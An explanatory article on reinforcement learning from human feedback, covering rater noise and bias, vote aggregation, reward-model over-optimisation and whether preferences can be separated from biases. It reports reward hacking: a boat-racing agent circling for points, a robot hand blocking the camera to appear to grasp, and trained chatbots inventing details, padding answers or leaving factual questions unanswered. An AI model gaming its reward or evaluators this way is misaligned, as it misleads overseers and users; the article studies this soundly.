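# Learning from noisy, asynchronous and infrequent human feedback: how to aggregate it without inheriting its bias

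## How an agent learns from the judgements of many people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula for the score, so researchers ask people to say whether the program did well, or which of two attempts was better, and train it on their answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early work on it used simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The people who answer, here called raters, may be paid annotators, volunteers or the users of a product. They make mistakes, answer when it suits them, and see only a small part of what the program does.

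### A robot in a kitchen

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm must slide open one cabinet, then open a microwave, then swing open a hinged cabinet.

The agent is the program that controls the arm. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means where the gripper is, how it is turned and how far each door is open. An action is one thing the agent can do next, such as nudging the gripper left or closing its fingers. An episode is one attempt from start to stop, after which the arm returns to its starting position. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In practice it is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action, and learning means changing that network.

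The reward is the number that comes back after an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as the average, over many episodes, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of the same reward today. An untrained policy is close to random, so the arm starts by waving about. Some of that waving is useful. Acting in order to find out what is possible, and not to score well now, goes by the name of exploration.

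### Why ask people at all

The obvious reward for the kitchen task is 1 when the cabinet is open and 0 otherwise. This is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but an arm that moves at random almost never opens a cabinet. The reward is therefore 0 in almost every episode, and an attempt that brushed the handle scores the same as one that hit the wall.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into this problem with a simulated arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and press it onto another. Rewarded only for success, the agent could learn to grasp a brick or to stack one already in its gripper, but it made no progress when it had to do both in a row. It learned the whole task from the success-only reward when episodes began partway along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks, but this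 requires such a controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

The other solution is to reward partial progress. Popov and colleagues gave the arm 0.125 for getting its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it, with further terms that rose smoothly as the distances shrank. This worked, but earlier drafts of the formula had failed. Under one, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the reward for holding it. Under another, it flipped the brick over, because the formula measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick. The kitchen needs a formula with three branches, one for each door. When Torne and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on hand-written rewards like this one, it did badly on most of their tasks. They attributed this to the formulas, which they had not tried to tune.

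A formula can also seem reasonable and still reward the wrong behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent using the points as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, scoring about 20% more than human players. NetHack, a dungeon game, shows why researchers take such risks. The real goal is to fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface, but agents achieve this so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high scorers stayed near the entrance and killed monsters.

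Writing the reward can be as hard as solving the task, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. But people often know good behaviour when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, which is easy to judge but very hard to define in terms of the robot's sensors.

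### What a rater can tell the agent

The most direct form of feedback is reward and punishment, where a person watches the arm and gives it points or takes them away. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting feedback, calls this evaluative feedback and includes yes-or-no verdicts in the category. The learner can tell from a score how good the rater thought the behaviour was, but not what the arm should have done instead. A thumbs up or down carries even less information, because an arm that stops a centimetre short of the handle gets the same thumbs down as one that smashes into the microwave. A scale from 1 to 10 carries more, but only if a 7 means the same thing from every rater and from one day to the next.

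Comparisons avoid the problem of the scale. The volunteers in the kitchen experiment saw two pictures of the scene and clicked on the one closer to the finished task, or on "I don't know". Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison gives only the order of two states, not how much better one is. One attempt is still ranked above the other even when both are hopeless.

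In a correction, the rater supplies the action that the arm should have taken. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) points out that this also implies the original action was wrong. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a self-driving system in which a person can take over the car during training. The learner can imitate the corrected behaviour or treat it as preferred to what the agent did. The rater must know how to do the task, as with a demonstration, where the person performs the whole task.

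*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds descriptions to this list, in which people state something about the task or its features, and Metz and colleagues include unintentional signals, such as facial expressions. But comparisons are so dominant in practice that many researchers use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater's answer is "left" or "right", and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952. It supposes that every option has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one option to the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

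probability that a rater prefers A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A is a picture of the gripper on the cabinet handle, with a score of 2.39, and B is a picture of the gripper dangling over the worktop, with a score of 1.00. The difference is 1.39 and exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, so raters should pick A 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and doubling the gap to 2.78 gives 94%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

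Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, note that comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. Predictions depend only on those differences, so adding 100 to both pictures' scores leaves every prediction the same.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from answers. If ten raters compare the two kitchen pictures and eight choose the handle, the scores that make those answers most likely are 1.39 apart. This is the simplest form of aggregation, which turns ten conflicting judgements into one number. Real systems rarely show the same pair ten times. They use a neural network to compute the score from the contents of the picture, so an answer about one pair also shifts the scores of similar states.

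The model assumes that people make fewer and fewer mistakes as the gap widens. At a gap of 7, it predicts about one mistake in 1,100 answers, which is fewer than any real rater would make. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, whatever the pictures show. This lowers the 80% above to 77% and keeps every prediction at or below 95%.

### The usual procedure

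The same 2017 paper set the pattern for most later work. The system records the agent as it acts and selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A rater says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The system discards pairs that the rater can't compare. Raters take three to five seconds on average to answer.

The answers train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how raters would score a piece of behaviour. Training adjusts the predicted scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, as if that reward came from the kitchen itself. The updated policy's behaviour provides new clips and new questions for the raters. These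 steps all run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for the raters.

The method takes little of people's time because the reward model does nearly all of the judging. Raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for this behaviour.

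However, people have to keep comparing new clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. The clips had shown only early behaviour, and the reward model had learned only part of what counts in Pong.

Training a chatbot follows the same plan. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode is usually over after one answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers it. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions, fit a reward model to many such choices, and then train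 the language model against it. Because the starting model is already good at a great deal, they maximise

predicted reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of the answers have shifted and β sets how much that costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to go anywhere may find answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert now treats RLHF as one stage of training among several, best suited to style and to preferences that are hard to pin down. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, developers also use rewards that need no rater.

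### What is wrong with the answers

Whichever variant developers choose, the policy moves towards the behaviour that the raters' answers favour, even when those answers are mistaken. Torne and colleagues wanted to use casual volunteers, whose feedback they expected to be "noisy, asynchronous and infrequent".

Noise is random error that differs from one judgement to the next. For example, a volunteer comparing kitchen pictures on a phone might mean to tap the left-hand button but tap the right-hand one.

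Raters give asynchronous feedback when it suits them, while the agent keeps acting and learning. For example, a volunteer may judge a picture at lunch that was taken that morning. By then the robot arm has practised for hours and moves differently.

Infrequent feedback covers only a small share of what the agent does. In the kitchen experiment, the system sent out 20 comparison questions after every 50 attempts. If nobody replied within 30 seconds, it discarded the questions and continued training.

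Averaging many judgements reduces noise but not bias, which is systematic error that pushes judgements in the same direction. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from the 2017 project, in which raters watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More raters would not have corrected the error, because they would have seen the same misleading view. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

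Prompt, frequent feedback from experts would avoid much of this, but Torne and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive. They propose Human Guided Exploration, which aims to keep the errors in cheaper feedback out of the policy by using people's judgements only to choose where the arm explores, not to train the policy.

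## Random error and systematic error: what averaging removes

Suppose several people score a picture of the kitchen from 0 to 100 according to how close the robot is to finishing, and the correct score is 60. Each person's score is then a sum:

score = truth + bias + noise

A camera angle that makes the gripper look closer to the handle than it is, for example, adds the same bias to everyone's score. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of how far one score typically strays. The average of n independent scores then has noise of only σ/√n, but its bias is the same for every n. The root-mean-square error of the average, which is the usual measure of how far it misses, is

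√(bias² + σ²/n)

If raters share a bias of 8 points and their independent random errors have a standard deviation of 20, the root-mean-square error is 21.5 points for one rater and 8.9 for the average of 25. Averaging 10,000 raters reduces it to about 8.0, and adding more cannot bring it below 8 because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias.

A bias that adds 8 points to both pictures does no harm, because comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. A bias does harm when it favours some behaviours over others, as the single camera did with the simulated hand.

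### Majority votes

The simplest way to average comparisons is to take a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). He also assumed that votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. On these assumptions, a majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

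If each of 15 raters is right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of 15. The majority is right when k is at least 8, so its accuracy is the sum of this formula from k = 8 to k = 15. With p at 70%, the sum is 95%. With p at 40%, it is only 21%, and a larger group does even worse.

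| Number of raters | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time | Four questions at 70% for every one at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

People who guess between two answers are right half the time, so an accuracy of 40% means that something is misleading the raters. The encyclopedia gives the example of a trial with a witness who seems honest but is lying. Every additional juror who believes the witness makes the wrong verdict more certain.

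Raters who do well overall can still do badly on some questions, as in the last column of the table. Going from one rater to 15 helps a good deal, but going from 15 to 101 barely helps, because the majority becomes less accurate on the misleading questions as it becomes more accurate on the others. With an unlimited number of raters, the majority would be right on exactly the 80% of questions where individuals are right more often than not. This also assumes that each question has a right answer, which may not be true when raters want different things.

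### Raters who make the same mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve because volunteers who never meet still look at the same picture, read the same instructions and often share a language and assumptions. When one volunteer gets a question wrong, the others are therefore more likely to get it wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but leaves these common causes in place.

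A correlation, written ρ, expresses how strongly errors go together. It is 0 if one rater's errors carry no information about another's, and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same errors. Correlation raises the variance of an average from σ²/n to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which means that n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026), which derives the same limit, gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones.

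Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine language models were when the models acted as judges. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

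People did better, with Kohli estimating across three datasets that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. These estimates probably overstate how independent people are, because the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

### Random flips and one-sided flips

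Another way to picture a rater's mistake is as a flip: the rater should have said "left" but said "right". Suppose that careful raters would prefer picture A to picture B with probability p, and that some accident, such as a slip of the thumb, flips a fraction ε of all answers regardless of what the pictures show. The recorded preference is then

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The flips move the recorded share of answers closer to 50%, but they do not change which picture has the majority as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. If 80% of raters would choose the picture with the gripper on the handle and 20% of answers flip, 68% of the recorded answers still favour that picture. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two pictures falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the reward model ranks them correctly but underestimates how much better the handle picture is. Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance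 that a rater answers at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers are right by luck.

Random flips increase the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better. For options close in quality, a flip rate of ε multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 9 at one third.

Flips that depend on the content can do more damage than random flips, even when there are fewer of them. Suppose 60% of raters, on careful reading, would prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one. Of these raters, 30% are swayed by length and choose the padded answer, and nobody errs in the other direction. The short answer then loses with 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the votes, although only 18% of all votes are wrong. Asking more raters would only make this wrong result look more certain. If 30% of all votes had flipped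 at random instead, the short answer would still have won, with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, the label always went to the better answer. In the other, they drew the label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. As the number of comparisons grew, the best quality they could reach by choosing answers with the smaller models followed the same general curve in both versions, although the fit was slightly looser with noisy labels. The changes were more common for close pairs, but the better answer was always more likely to win, which is not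 guaranteed with human raters.

### How often raters are wrong or inconsistent

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) measured human errors directly in an older experiment. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of videos of agents playing eight Atari games. The researchers collected six answers for each pair and used the majority answer, which was wrong about 12% of the time for Breakout, 37% for Beam Rider, 41% for Enduro, and between 15% and 24% for the other five games.

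These errors remained after a majority vote. In Beam Rider, the majority was right 63% of the time. If the workers erred independently, individuals were right only about 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. If they were more accurate than that, they tended to make the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues suspected that some had clicked at random.

Training often succeeded despite the labeling errors. In Beam Rider, the agent scored 3,457 points, while the best video the workers had seen reached 1,332. In Enduro, the labels were only about four percentage points less accurate than in Beam Rider, but the agent scored almost zero. The same method had reached 587 points in Enduro with correct rankings. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether training will work.

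Most judgements of chatbots can't be checked against a game score. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for raters who contradicted themselves. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. They compared the scores each person gave to pairs of very similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

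The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is normal and not limited to a few careless people. But the PluriHarms rate probably overstates error. In 392 of the 673 cases, one request was more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores could be correct. In the 281 cases where the two requests meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

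Ghafouri and colleagues offer four explanations for why a person scores the same reply differently on different occasions. Some raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Other raters construct a preference from whatever comes to mind at the time. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next. Sometimes the measurement fails, as when a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. Finally, some people have a real view that has not yet settled.

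The researchers applied these categories to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had inconsistently scored identical answers to the same prompt. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement failures and 1 unsettled view. The counts depend on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about, say, the wording of a greeting.

These inconsistencies did not average out in PluriHarms, as pure noise would. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also does not show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others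 would lead to a better reward model.

Consistency checks also miss stable biases. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time, even if the developers meant something else.

### Why training makes a small bias worse

Training can reinforce the wrong behaviours even when the reward model is accurate on average, because the behaviours with the highest predicted reward tend to be ones the model overrates.

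This happens even when the errors are random. Suppose a chatbot has 100 possible answers to a question, each worth 50 points, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest predicted score will be about 75. With 10,000 possible answers, it will be about 89, but the answer with that score will still be worth 50.

A systematic error is worse when the policy can exploit it repeatedly. Suppose raters slightly favour long answers, and the reward model has learned to add one point per 100 words. If the raters compared answers of 150 to 250 words, this bias was never worth more than one point, and nobody would have noticed it. A policy that learns to write 850-word answers gains 6 points over the longest of those answers without its answers being any more useful.

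Chatbots can also have the same problem as the Pong agent. Liu and colleagues point out that training shifts the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the raters' comparisons, and the reward model may score those answers wrongly.

This is usually called over-optimisation. In a 2023 experiment, which Aouad and colleagues summarise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure true quality throughout. As the policy moved away from its starting point, quality first rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then stalled or fell.

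Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement is illusory. They took two small language models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, and trained each separately against a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model. The two reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and predicted new ones equally well, with 79.8% accuracy. The researchers defined true quality as the average of two larger reward models' scores.

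By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward had no matching gain in true quality. This share grew during training. In one run, it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, and true quality levelled off at around step 370.

Policies trained against the two reward models developed different bad habits, which the models' identical accuracy did not predict. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against it invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

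Training did not amplify every blind spot in the reward models. Both models failed to penalize answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave such answers extra reward, so the policies did not produce them noticeably more often after training.

In these experiments true quality mostly levelled off without falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But true quality can also fall sharply, as it did in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where a model was trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Its accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

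More comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable quality rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only 40%. Their labels came from the same model that defined true quality, so even this slow improvement depends on raters having no shared bias. The same was true of Wang and colleagues' experiment, where all the over-optimisation arose without any human error. If raters share a bias, more comparisons will teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

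## Whether bias can be found and removed using the feedback alone

Suppose raters prefer a long answer to a short one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this puts the two scores 1.39 apart. The long answer may really be better by 1.39 units. But the answers may also be equally good, with raters who favour length by 1.39 units. If length simply adds to an answer's appeal, the model becomes

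log(0.80 / 0.20) = quality gap + length bias = 1.39

and one equation cannot fix two unknowns. A quality gap of 1 and a bias of 0.39 fit exactly as well. So do a gap of −1 and a bias of 2.39, in which case most raters are choosing the worse answer. More comparisons of the same pair would not settle the split.

Comparing raters with one another doesn't reveal a bias they all share, because methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as Dawid–Skene, count the shared error as correct. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem for users with confirmation bias, who learn more from welcome results than from unwelcome ones. An observer cannot distinguish such a user from an unbiased user whose environment has rescaled rewards. The paper therefore proposes intervening by using techniques for tampering with a learner's rewards as a diagnostic test.

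### Values and errors in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the choices. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

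Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore its reward function and always produce that behaviour. A rater who always clicks on the longer answer may love long answers, or may hate them and click on them by reflex.

Nobody would believe in that planner, and scientists normally reject far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out both the planner and the reward function. They then construct three far-fetched explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

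- The person wants nothing and acts from blind habit.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they fulfil it perfectly.
- The person wishes to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the action they like least.

Each pair of planner and reward function can be written as the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour, plus a few lines of code. No other pair can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function would also reproduce the behaviour.

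A worse explanation reverses both halves of the true one, so that the person wants the opposite of what they really want and their planner works against whatever goals it is given. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. Written as a program, the reversed explanation is almost as short as the true one because it adds only two minus signs, so simplicity gives no good reason to prefer a person's values to their exact opposite.

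Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step but do not prove it, so it remains a conjecture. They think the explanation a sensible person would accept is much more complex than the far-fetched ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds. They conclude that the observer must bring in "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no amount of observation can supply.

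They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She may stay in because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes from his confidence that he has the winning cards. She makes the same choice either way, so an observer can't tell from it which she wants. Someone who could see her reasoning might be able to, because in the first case she works from the cards and in the second from Bob's manner.

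### Objections to the argument

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018, but the published reviews contain several objections. One reviewer found the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified in the submitted version, and pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same impossibility result in 2017. The rebuttal persuaded this reviewer about complexity but not about novelty. Another reviewer objected that the paper involved no human subjects, and that existing methods work well enough in practice even though they aren't guaranteed to recover the true reward.

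The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people's behaviour comes from a planner working on a set of values, the shortest program for the behaviour might consist of that planner and those values. Each far-fetched explanation would then contain the true one plus a few extra lines, so the true one would be shorter and Occam's razor would favour it. A physicist could also replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that ever happens, so the same argument seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe.

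A reasonable reply to the comparison with physics is that physicists mostly want a theory to predict events, whereas the developer needs to know which of a rater's clicks were mistakes. A theory that predicts every click may still not identify them. The reversed explanation also more or less survives the objection, because it is only a few symbols longer than the true one, and a different choice of programming language could make it the shorter of the two.

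People work out what others want every day. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and take it as evidence that people share assumptions about one another that they did not get from observation. Asking raters directly also requires assumptions, because an answer such as "I picked the long one by mistake" is another piece of behaviour. It helps only if raters usually know about their mistakes and report them truthfully.

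Under this argument, a developer may still be able to correct bias in a set of comparisons, but every correction rests on an assumption from outside them. Some of these assumptions are much easier to believe than others. Hardly anyone would dispute that raters are not trying to pick the answer they like least, and this assumption rules out the reversed explanation. But it doesn't show how much of the 1.39 comes from quality and how much from length.

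### Assuming a model of human error, or learning one

The standard assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and all their errors are random. The Bradley–Terry model is one version of this assumption. When feedback is interpreted this way, any systematic error ends up in the estimate of what the person wants.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage from wrongly assuming noisy rationality. They used simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They built 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and the illusion of control. An observer watched up to 30 of a person's actions and estimated which reward function the person had. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality,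 the estimate could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the person doesn't value the larger reward much more.

But an observer who got the type of bias right and its strength wrong still did much better in many cases than one who assumed noisy rationality. A biased person's reward function could even be easier to infer than a rational person's. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, an observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned could remove half of the initial uncertainty about the reward function if the driver looked three steps ahead, and almost none if the driver looked seven steps ahead. The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function, while the one who looked three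 steps ahead would leave the road to overtake, but only if speed mattered enough.

Since assuming the wrong bias can be so harmful, an obvious alternative is to learn the bias from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who misses a deadline after allowing two weeks for a paper that takes longer. A program that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

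The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids. One was perfectly rational, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner. They then inferred each person's reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would collect by pursuing the inferred function.

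| How the researchers obtained the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

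The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's point experimentally. That version was the best at predicting behaviour, correctly predicting 72% of a perfectly rational person's actions on new grids, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. Yet its explanation of the behaviour had almost nothing to do with what the person wanted.

Both successful versions relied on something besides the observed behaviour, either known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly rational. Learning also reduced the reward obtained. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a compromise between flexible learning and what psychologists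 already know. Their method also assumes that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of human error must be, and proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who deviates from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This example is contrived, because the person deviates only at the exact actions in the record.

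The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between assumed and real behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour responds to a change in the reward. Halving the gap halves the largest error that the bound allows. The bound holds only if an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, making chocolate better should never cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Many natural biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it. They warn that relying on the bound in such a case could give a disastrous result with no sign of trouble.

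The researchers tested the bound with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect piloting misestimated where they wanted to land. This error shrank steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model. The result supports the bound, but the researchers built the improved model by imitating the same ten players, on a task where the location of the pad was known. A developer who wants to know what users value does not have the correct answer in advance.

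The people in these experiments performed a task rather than compared answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to raters and suggests that developers could correct for bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. It also notes that new biases may appear as AI improves and rating becomes harder, so a model of current errors may not fit later ones. The report says that raters may have a "baseline preference or bias" for longer responses. Comparisons alone don't show whether this is a preference or a bias.

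### Correcting for a known nuisance

A developer who suspects one particular bias can measure it. Add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

We can then make a matched pair by padding one answer with words that add nothing. The quality terms cancel, leaving only the effect of length. If raters choose the padded version 65% of the time, and the padding equals the difference in length between the original two answers, the effect of length is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Subtracting this from 1.39 leaves a quality gap of 0.77, so raters who did not care about length would choose the long answer 68% of the time, not 80%. With 400 independent matched comparisons, the margin of error on the 0.62 is about ±0.2.

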